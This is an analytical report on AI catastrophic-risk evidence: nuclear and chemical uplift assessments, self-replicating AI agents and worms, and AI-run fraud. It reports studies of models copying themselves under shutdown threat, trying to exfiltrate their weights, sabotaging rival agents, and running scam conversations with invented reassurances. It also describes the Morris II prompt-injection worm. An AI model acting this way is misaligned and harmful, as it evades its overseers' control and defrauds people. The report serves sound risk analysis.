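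As an example with invented numbers, suppose a terrorist group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining enough fissile material and, if it does, a 20% chance of turning it into a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 5,000. Perfect advice could at best make the second step certain, raising the overall chance to 1 in 1,000. If better security cut the chance of obtaining the material to 1 in 100,000, the overall chance could not exceed that, however good the advice.

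A fivefold increase would still matter for a weapon that could kill more than 100,000 people in a city. But that figure is an upper limit that assumes perfect help, and a real model would give much less. Governments, unlike terrorists, can build the plants, and AI could save their engineers time at many stages. The spread of nuclear weapons to more states is therefore a more plausible concern than a terrorist building one with a chatbot's help.

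### Detecting dangerous nuclear questions

AI companies have trouble testing their models for nuclear danger because the information they would need to check the answers is classified. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that manages the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. NNSA staff tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

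After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a secrecy level that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic used it to build a *classifier*, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email, and announced the result in August 2025.

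The agency couldn't share classified material and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

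Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, whereas almost all real nuclear conversations are harmless. A set of 300 prompts would have included only about 80 harmless ones, and a classifier that made no mistakes on those 80 could still wrongly flag up to about 4% of harmless conversations. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, a classifier that wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would raise more than 100 false alarms for every dangerous conversation it caught.

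The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East when Anthropic applied it to a share of Claude's traffic. A further automated step, which looks at several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately dangerous prompts and didn't know it was running. Those are the only correct detections the company described, so the evidence that the classifier works comes from simulated attacks.

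Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the project security theatre. She argues in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets, a filter has nothing to protect. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because Anthropic's announcement covers how well the classifier works but not how much the tested models knew about weapons. Khlaaf is right that a filter can't remove a danger that was never there. But even a model without secrets might help someone build a weapon by explaining and combining public facts, and a flagged conversation can reveal what someone is planning even if the answers were useless.

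### Dirty bombs

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The usual example is a "dirty bomb", which combines the material with conventional explosives (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025). No terrorist group is known to have set one off.

The blast from a dirty bomb would probably kill more people than the radiation. Most of the damage would come from evacuation, cleanup and fear. In 1987, an accident with radioactive material in Goiânia, Brazil, killed four people, but about 112,000 sought screening. A dirty bomb could therefore kill very few people and still cause more than $1 billion of damage, which would meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

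The main obstacle to building a radiological weapon is obtaining strongly radioactive material without getting caught or fatally exposed. Expert advice helps little with that, and the other steps don't require rare knowledge, so a better chatbot makes less difference here than it does for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### The assessments of 2026

The companies' published assessments now deal mainly with biological weapons, somewhat with chemical weapons and very little with radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for all four types. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the new policy, covers four priority threats. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and none concerns radiological or nuclear weapons. The August edition also named only chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of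 the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about it. Also in August, OpenAI listed biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as areas in which its models were approaching dangerous capabilities.

Chemical risks get much less testing than biological ones, even though the two are grouped together. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported five kinds of automated test for chemical and biological risk, all of them biological. The chemical evidence came largely from experts who worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

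Anthropic nevertheless treats the model as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. It judged the remaining risk, with its safeguards in place, to be "low, but still not negligible". In February it had called the same category of risk "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the few world-class specialists an attacker would need for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Reviewers again found the model's plans too optimistic. The model also presented guesses as figures and got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors. In June, however, Anthropic had judged that the previous model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

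Anthropic reached the same conclusion about new weapons for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the September assessment, called for more trials with people and for independent assessments. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the international report by Bengio and colleagues finds that AI can help with chemical and biological work, but that its effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain because chemical and biological weapons are hard to produce in practice.

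Anthropic has said it focused on biology early on because of the scale of the possible consequences. Secrecy is probably another reason nuclear results are scarce, since a company needs a government's help to produce them and may not be free to publish them. Even so, more than 100 experts met in California in April to consider how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. The law has long restricted certain chemical compounds and their ingredients, but *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* notes that research on misuse has mostly focused on other fields.

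Giving nuclear and radiological weapons less attention is reasonable as long as governments keep control of the materials. The case for giving chemical weapons less attention is weaker. A chemical attack can't grow into a pandemic, but the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed people with chemical weapons after failing with biological ones. Anthropic's three chemistry experts disagreed by almost the full width of the scale about how much current models would have helped the cult.

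## AI agents that copy themselves

Every weapons scenario begins with a person who wants to cause harm. An AI agent that copies itself could keep operating after that person lost interest or was imprisoned, and it might not need such a person at all. Researchers and journalists use "self-replication" to mean at least four different things, and a defence against one may not work against another.

### Four kinds of self-replication

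*Weight copying* is the most literal kind of self-copying. An agent transfers a model's weights and the software needed to run them to another machine, then starts a second working model there. The new copy doesn't depend on the old one.

*AI-guided malware* is a malicious program that uses a model to decide how to attack each machine it encounters, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. If the malware copies the model along with itself, this is also weight copying. Otherwise it must connect to a model running elsewhere.

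*Self-copying text* is a message that, without any software of its own, gets an AI assistant to repeat it in whatever the assistant sends next. It spreads like a chain letter, which readers copy and send to their friends.

In *hosted-agent copying*, the agent uses a company's model over the internet. Apart from the model, it consists only of instructions, stored memory and a small program that passes messages to and from the model. If the agent copies these to a new server and connects them to the same model, it creates a second agent without copying the model's weights.

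| Kind | What must be available | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight copying | The weights, access to another machine, and usually specialised chips | The machine's owner or the cloud company that rents it out |
| AI-guided malware | Vulnerable machines, and a model the malware can carry or reach | The machines' owners, and the model's host if a company runs it |
| Self-copying text | AI assistants that read strangers' messages and send their own without asking | The assistants' makers, email providers, and users who insist on approving messages |
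| Hosted-agent copying | An account with the model's owner, a cheap server and a way to pay | The model's owner, by closing the account |

A developer therefore has the most control over hosted agents and the least over copies of an open-weight model, which it cannot recall. Its control over the most capable closed models falls in between, because an agent built on one would have to steal the model's weights before it could copy them anywhere.

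### The first claims and the first benchmark

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. An agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials when told to make a working copy of itself, and one using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 succeeded in 9 of 10. The following year, the team reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves.

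*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Fudan agents already had access to the place where the copy was to run. They did not have to break in, pay for anything or avoid detection. They only had to move files and start a program, which is routine work for a system administrator. The results showed that models had become competent at that work, which is rather less than the term "red line" suggested.

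In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute took a more cautious approach with RepliBench, which separately tests the parts of autonomous replication, namely obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, setting up copies, and keeping those copies running. None of the seven frontier models tested could do all four. The best ones were consistently good at dealing with companies that rent out computing power, but struggled to set up copies and to keep their access to the machines.

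Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would meet it. The institute also said that even success on every part would not guarantee success from start to finish. An agent with a 50% chance at each of four stages would complete all four about 6% of the time. However, the institute's scores for replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

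### Breaking in and then copying

Air and colleagues, who work with the research group Palisade, combined the stages in May 2026. Each agent had to break into a test server, install a model on it and get the new copy to answer questions, with no human help after the opening instruction. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments across the project.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
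|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model that the researchers had supplied. The 81% for Claude refers to these installations. Only the Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves.

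Air and colleagues report the rates without refusals first, which is sensible for measuring ability. The rates for all runs are closer to what a careless user would get. The difference offers little reassurance for an open-weight model, because someone determined to misuse the model can remove its safety training.

Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in every run but rarely produced a working copy. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 usually did, so nearly all the improvement came from better system administration rather than better hacking.

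A worm also needs copies that can make further copies. When Qwen3.5-122B ran on a server that an earlier agent had set up, it copied itself to a second server in 9% of attempts. From there it copied itself to a third in 6% of attempts, excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had rented all four machines and stopped the experiment after the third copy.

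At success rates between 6% and 19%, a copy would need to try between 5 and 17 suitable servers, on average, to produce one more copy, and more than that for the number of copies to grow. The researchers told each agent which server to attack, so the experiment didn't test whether agents could find servers themselves. Air and colleagues think finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

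The servers were also easy targets. Each had one deliberate flaw, lacked the defences a company would normally install, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The study is good evidence that a model can complete the whole sequence when every step is fairly simple, but it doesn't show how often a model would succeed against a maintained network.

### An adaptive worm

A month later, a team led from the University of Toronto reported the most developed example of AI-guided malware so far. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm that used an open-weight model small enough to run on one specialised chip. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices, which they had set up with common, real weaknesses. They ran the experiment 15 times,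 for seven days each.

On average the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the 33-machine network. A typical run produced about five generations of copies, and no run produced more than seven. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited (23.1 of 31.3).

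Computer owners can stop an ordinary worm by fixing the few flaws it relies on, but the Toronto worm could look for another way in. It also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. Announcing a fix would therefore also help the worm attack any organisation that takes months to install updates.

The worm ran its model on infected machines, so each new infection cost its operator nothing, and no AI company could cut it off. But machines too weak to run the model depended on infected ones that could, so those stronger machines would be an obvious place for defenders to start.

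The worm spread slowly, to about three machines a day, and nobody was trying to stop it. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding and did not tell it to be discreet. An alert security team might have caught this version early, but a criminal would have no reason to leave out stealth features. The researchers informed the Canadian government and withheld details that would help someone build a copy. According to Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, outside experts disagreed about how alarming the result was, and some saw no cause for panic.

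### Television boxes

Both of those experiments needed specialised chips, which most computers lack. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether a model could copy itself without them. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) predicted in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices.

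Researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 off-brand television boxes that cost about $55 each, and it ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so a 500-word answer would take nearly half an hour. An agent may need hundreds of thousands of tokens for a long task, which would take a week or more at that speed. The researchers divided up the model themselves, so the experiment tested the hardware and not the model's ability to spread.

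Zhou and Freeman also found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. This matters because unfamiliar hardware is one of the things that stop ordinary malware.

The test that made headlines used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, had to reach each one and set up a working model on it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, while smaller models could do individual steps but not the full sequence. In the remaining trial it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻. The same article says GLM-5.2 was installing a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. As with Claude Opus 4.6 in the Palisade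 study, a strong model was installing a weaker one, and nobody showed that the weaker one could have continued the copying on its own.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target devices required no password. Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged much of this. They called the results an upper bound and wrote, as Saxton reports, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Anthropic sells closed models and might benefit if people came to fear open ones, but its researchers were fairly candid about the experiment's limits.

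Their prediction is based on the past improvement of small models, which will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. When small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model also rose, from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The smallest models are still a long way behind. When Saxton had a one-billion-parameter model control three household devices, it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

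Criminals have hijacked huge numbers of devices like these without AI. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) judged the threat less novel than it seems. The Kimwolf network had more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. 华尔街见闻 reports Anthropic's estimate that an AI worm on that scale would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is tiny by an AI company's standards, but it would still be about 133,000 slow copies in private homes, with no central way to turn them off. Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to take days to double in number, which would give the authorities some time to react. But the authorities would also have to persuade many people to unplug their television boxes.

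### Messages that spread through AI assistants

Self-copying text can spread even if the victim has no model weights or AI chips. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, named after an early internet worm. In their tests, an email containing hostile text caused an AI email assistant to reveal private information and copy the text into its replies. An assistant that received one of these replies could then do the same.

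The researchers ran Morris II against assistants they had built for the test, so it did not infect any assistants used by the public. How far such a message could spread depends on how many people let an assistant read incoming mail and send replies unsupervised. Few did in 2024, but agents have become much more common since, so self-copying text now has more potential targets.

Self-copying text is the easiest of the four kinds to interrupt. If an assistant has to ask before sending a message, the chain of copies stops at the first user who reads the draft. Email companies can also block a hostile message once they have seen it, as they do with spam. These measures make assistants less convenient, however, and people buy assistants partly to avoid approving every email. Unlike a copied model, self-copying text also can't survive by itself, because it does nothing until an assistant reads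 it.

### Copying without being told to

All the agents that copied models in these experiments did so because they were told to. Copying on instruction is enough for misuse, since a criminal can give the same instruction. A loss of control would also require an agent to copy itself without being told to.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models for self-replication. The researchers told each agent that it was a service running on a cluster of computers and had to keep up with a surge in requests. The instructions did not mention copying, but the agents had the access they needed to copy themselves. Because starting extra copies is the standard remedy for a busy service, the researchers counted how often an agent made more copies than the task required. In a second situation, an automated process kept shutting the service down. Each model had ten trials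 in each situation.

| Model | Too many copies when busy | Too many copies when threatened with shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that more than half the models had a strong tendency towards uncontrolled replication. The reversals in the table are more informative than that total. For example, a developer who had tested Claude Sonnet 4 only on a busy service would have thought it completely restrained.

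"Uncontrolled" is a strong word for this behaviour. Most of the extra copies were of a service that the agent was supposed to keep running, on computers it was supposed to manage. The study's definition of self-replication also requires an agent to copy its weights, but the closed models' weights stayed on their developers' servers. For those models, the study measured hosted-agent copying instead.

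Some of the more detailed conclusions rest on very few trials. When Zhang and colleagues told OpenAI's o4-mini not to use the cluster's resources, it copied itself in 2 of 10 trials, down from 9. When they added that failure would lead to its shutdown, it copied itself in 3 of 10. They saw a worrying tendency to ignore rules when self-preservation was at stake, but the two results differ by one trial. They also write that the Claude models stopped copying themselves when told not to use resources, but in their own figures only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped, while Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten trials.

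Shanghai AI Lab, where these researchers work, has used similar tests in its risk reports. The July 2025 edition put most models in the lowest of three risk zones for self-replication and some reasoning models in the middle one. The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added the threat of shutdown to the test. In the earlier test, an agent could keep its service available by expanding it in place, so it had no reason to move elsewhere.

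In other experiments, models have tried to copy their weights, usually after researchers gave them a strong reason to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although its measure of replication ability had risen twelvefold.

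In August 2026, conflict between agents was reported as a more ordinary cause of unprompted copying. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged each other. In one, several agents shared a computer system, and each had to translate the same program into a different programming language without being told about the others. Within four hours of noticing one another, they decided that their rivals were interfering on purpose and started fighting, according to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026). Ticong's *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (2026) reports that the agents escalated to self-replicating malware.

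The agents were trying to finish some programming work. They were not copying their own weights, and the researchers had given them incompatible jobs, but nobody had threatened them with shutdown or asked for malware. A business could accidentally create much the same conflict by giving two agents overlapping tasks without telling them about the overlap.

METR studied the question inside AI companies in 2026, with the cooperation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It concluded that AI models had the means, motive and opportunity to operate small rogue deployments, according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin. A *rogue deployment* is a model running for purposes its developer has not authorised. A model inside the company is close to its own weights and the chips that run them, so it faces fewer obstacles than it would on the open internet. But the company is also unusually well placed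 to find the deployment and shut it down. METR's conclusion concerned small deployments, and a model would need considerably more skill to run one that could survive a determined search.

### Practical obstacles

The most common objection is that frontier models are too large to spread, as the expert in Live Science argued. According to Nolan, some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 5 terabytes. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 11 hours, and just holding them in memory would require more than 60 H100 chips. Hardly anyone has that many spare chips, and those who do would soon notice something using them.

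The network traffic from copying could also reveal the agent. The experts who spoke to Live Science expected a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network to look suspicious. Dubber and Lazar's point about undetected data thefts holds for some companies but not all. Firms that work with AI move large models around every day, Air and colleagues note, so a transfer that would stand out at a water utility might not stand out there. Each copy in Air and colleagues' experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations typically take 10 days to detect an intruder. An agent that kept up that pace and kept finding suitable machines could make many copies before anyone investigated.

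Size is much less of a problem for small open-weight models. Qwen3.6-27B needs one specialised chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and the Toronto worm's model also ran on one. Size is not a problem for hosted-agent copying or self-copying text, because someone else runs the model.

Smaller models can run on more devices but are less capable. A model that fits on a television box can barely carry out the steps in sequence, while one that can plan well needs hardware that is scarce and closely watched. That gap is steadily narrowing. In the Palisade test, Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a high-end home computer, matched GPT-5.4, and both did far better than GPT-5. However, the targets in that test were simple, and models have been unreliable on more realistic test networks.

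Copies might also improve by themselves. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found in November that small language models can in principle replicate and evolve, because selection improves them and adapts them to narrow niches. But selection also favoured copies with fewer random changes, and a language model can reduce its own rate of change to zero, which would stop it evolving. Hintze thinks that reproducing by teaching offspring is, for now, technically and economically infeasible for large models.

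The abilities to avoid detection and to keep running have been tested least. RepliBench found that models were poor at keeping their access to machines, but it tested the models of early 2025. The Toronto team left out stealth on purpose, and the Palisade team ended its chain after three copies. The Toronto worm ran the longest of these agents, for a week at a time, but on a network where nobody was looking for it. An agent on the internet would have to last for months while security companies studied it, cloud companies closed its accounts and owners wiped their machines. It would also have to pay for any computing power it did not steal.

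## AI agents that run scams

An AI agent that rents its computing power needs an income. People worry most about fraud as the source, because much of the work is writing messages. The phrase "AI scam" covers three things. In *AI-assisted fraud*, people run the scam and use a model for parts of it, such as translation. In *automated fraud*, software handles each victim from first contact to payment, but people still own the accounts, pay the bills and collect the money. A *self-funding agent* would keep the proceeds and spend them on its own running costs, so it could continue without anyone running it. Only the self-funding agent is part of the catastrophic scenario, and almost all the evidence is about the other two.

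### How much money online fraud takes

Victims reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud accounted for about 85% of the losses. The average loss across roughly a million complaints was $20,699, and 12,444 people aged 60 or over lost more than $100,000 each.

The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

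| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

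These shares depend on what victims noticed. The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone can't show that, because it would be the same if most scammers had not used AI.

Interviews with people inside the business are better evidence that the FBI's count is too low. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors forced to work there. The compounds specialise in winning a victim's affection over weeks and then selling them a fake investment. All 34 insiders who were asked about AI, from late 2024 onwards, said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. AI may therefore play some part in most scams of this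 type. But the same gangs were making a great deal of money before they had AI, so the losses it adds could be much smaller than the total losses in scams that use it.

Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime. ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* puts EU fraud losses in 2025 at $64.1 billion. If correct, that is about three times the FBI's total, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Europol says criminals already use voice chatbots to screen victims before a human takes over. It describes AI agents that plan and carry out crimes by themselves as still "a developing driver", but expects them to raise the threat from online fraud to unprecedented levels.

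### Can AI deceive people as well as a human can?

Most of the controlled studies concern phishing, which means tricking someone into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. Ordinary spam got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts and emails by AI each got 54%, and emails by AI with some human help got 56%.

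With about 25 people in each group, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 35% to 71%, so the study can't show that AI and the experts were equally good. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI researched each recipient and wrote to them individually. A human expert could do the same but would take far longer. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI lowers the cost of phishing than that it matches expert skill. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large.

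Click rates also vary widely with the set-up. In a later study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people (11%) clicked. No group received human-written emails, so the study shows that AI phishing fools some older people, but not that it fools more of them than human-written phishing does. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from an archive. That is a fairly easy standard to beat, because an archive presumably holds many messages that somebody had already recognised as phishing.

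Expensive scams usually depend on a long conversation rather than one email. To study such conversations, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat by text with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI system that followed the same general plan as the human. They trusted the AI more, by a statistically significant margin, and sent it at least 70% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% agreed to the AI's request, compared with 18% to the human's.

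Those percentages are about ten people and four people. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, in many cases, face punishment if they fail. Installing a free app is also a much smaller favour than handing over savings. Still, the AI kept up a believable friendship for a week, and that part of the scam takes the most labour. In one compound division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust.

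*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a study from the security company F-Secure, tested in November whether current models would run a complete scam conversation. The study asked ten models to play a seller who requests advance payment for something that will never arrive. The instructions were plain, with no tricks to get around safeguards. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). Eight models complied almost every time, while xAI's Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations.

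Nobody lost any money, because the same model also played the buyer. The buyers were designed to be persuadable and knew they were in a simulation, and Squire warns against comparing the success rate with real people's behaviour. The study does give a good measure of the models' willingness to scam. In 133 conversations, the seller took the money even though its reasoning or messages showed that it had recognised a possible scam. In conversations that went ahead, buyers who wanted proof of the seller's identity paid only 21% of the time, compared with about 90% for the others. Some models made up the reassurance that buyers asking for proof wanted.

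Counting only refusals would have given a misleading picture of safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only seven conversations, but in 88 of the other 113 it agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, so the buyer risked nothing.

### What AI companies have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on criminals they have banned. In August 2025, Anthropic described a romance-scam chatbot, a store selling stolen payment cards, and services that produced false identities, all of which used AI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reported bans on fraud networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), one Cambodian network was trying to make its existing work more efficient rather than building new workflows around AI.

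*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a scam that came closer to automation. A chatbot posing as a receptionist for a fake dating service talked to men in Indonesia, then passed them on to human staff and automated messages. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. The network still had separate departments, supervisors and daily staff reports. OpenAI concluded that AI-written content was not the decisive factor in the scams and influence campaigns it studied. In this case, paid advertising seemed to matter more.

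OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that was also a conventional criminal business. Its members used ChatGPT to write as invented people, to translate, and to keep records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps.

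Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. Companies also see only their own customers, so these accounts would miss a gang running an open-weight model on its own computers. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them. This ratio is encouraging but a poor measure of the balance of harm, because one scammer's request can produce a message that reaches thousands of people.

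Like the companies, the insiders reported no scam that AI ran from start to finish, though some had heard of gangs automating the first contact with victims. Managers gave the final stage, in which the victim hands over large sums, to their most experienced people because a mistake could waste weeks of work. The insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI. Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as AI gets cheaper and police raid more compounds.

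### What a self-funding agent would need

To support itself through fraud, an agent would have to earn more than it spends, retain the money, keep obtaining computing power and survive attempts to shut it down.

The cost of conversation is unlikely to stop a scam agent. Squire's 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total for both sides, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. Even if real people were so much warier than the simulated buyers that only one conversation in 1,000 led to a payment, the agent would spend about $15 on conversations for each $35 it received. The agent doesn't need a frontier model either. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model similar in size to one that copied itself in laboratory tests, received payment in 89 of its 120 conversations.

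The insiders who said forced labour was cheaper were speaking in 2024 and 2025 about relationships that last for weeks or months, while Squire's typical successful scam took three turns, so their claim may not contradict these figures. The figures cover only the conversation. A real scammer also has to reach victims and replace accounts that websites delete, which could easily cost more than the AI. Nobody seems to have published reliable financial accounts for an automated scam, so its true profit is unknown.

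Much less is known about whether an agent could hold money. Squire's test stopped at the point of payment, and she lists a way to move the money among the things a working scam would still need. In the compounds, upper management handled the laundering. Axios has pointed out that digital money gives AI agents a way into the economy, but a scam agent would also have to keep stolen money while victims, payment companies and police tried to recover it. Experienced criminals often fail at this. Europol reports that in November 2025, Swiss and German police seized over €25 million when they shut down a laundering service that had handled more than €1.3 billion since 2016. There appears to be no public test of whether an agent could do better.

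Computing power is cheap compared with the money lost to fraud. At $2 an hour, the average loss reported to the FBI would cover the rent on a suitable chip for more than a year. RepliBench showed that models can deal with the companies that rent out such chips, so the harder part is remaining a customer after complaints arrive. Some criminals avoid paying. Anthropic describes attackers who used stolen access to an AI service for about three weeks. An agent that could reliably steal computing power would have little need for fraud, so the scam scenario matters most for agents that are better at deceiving people than at breaking into computers.

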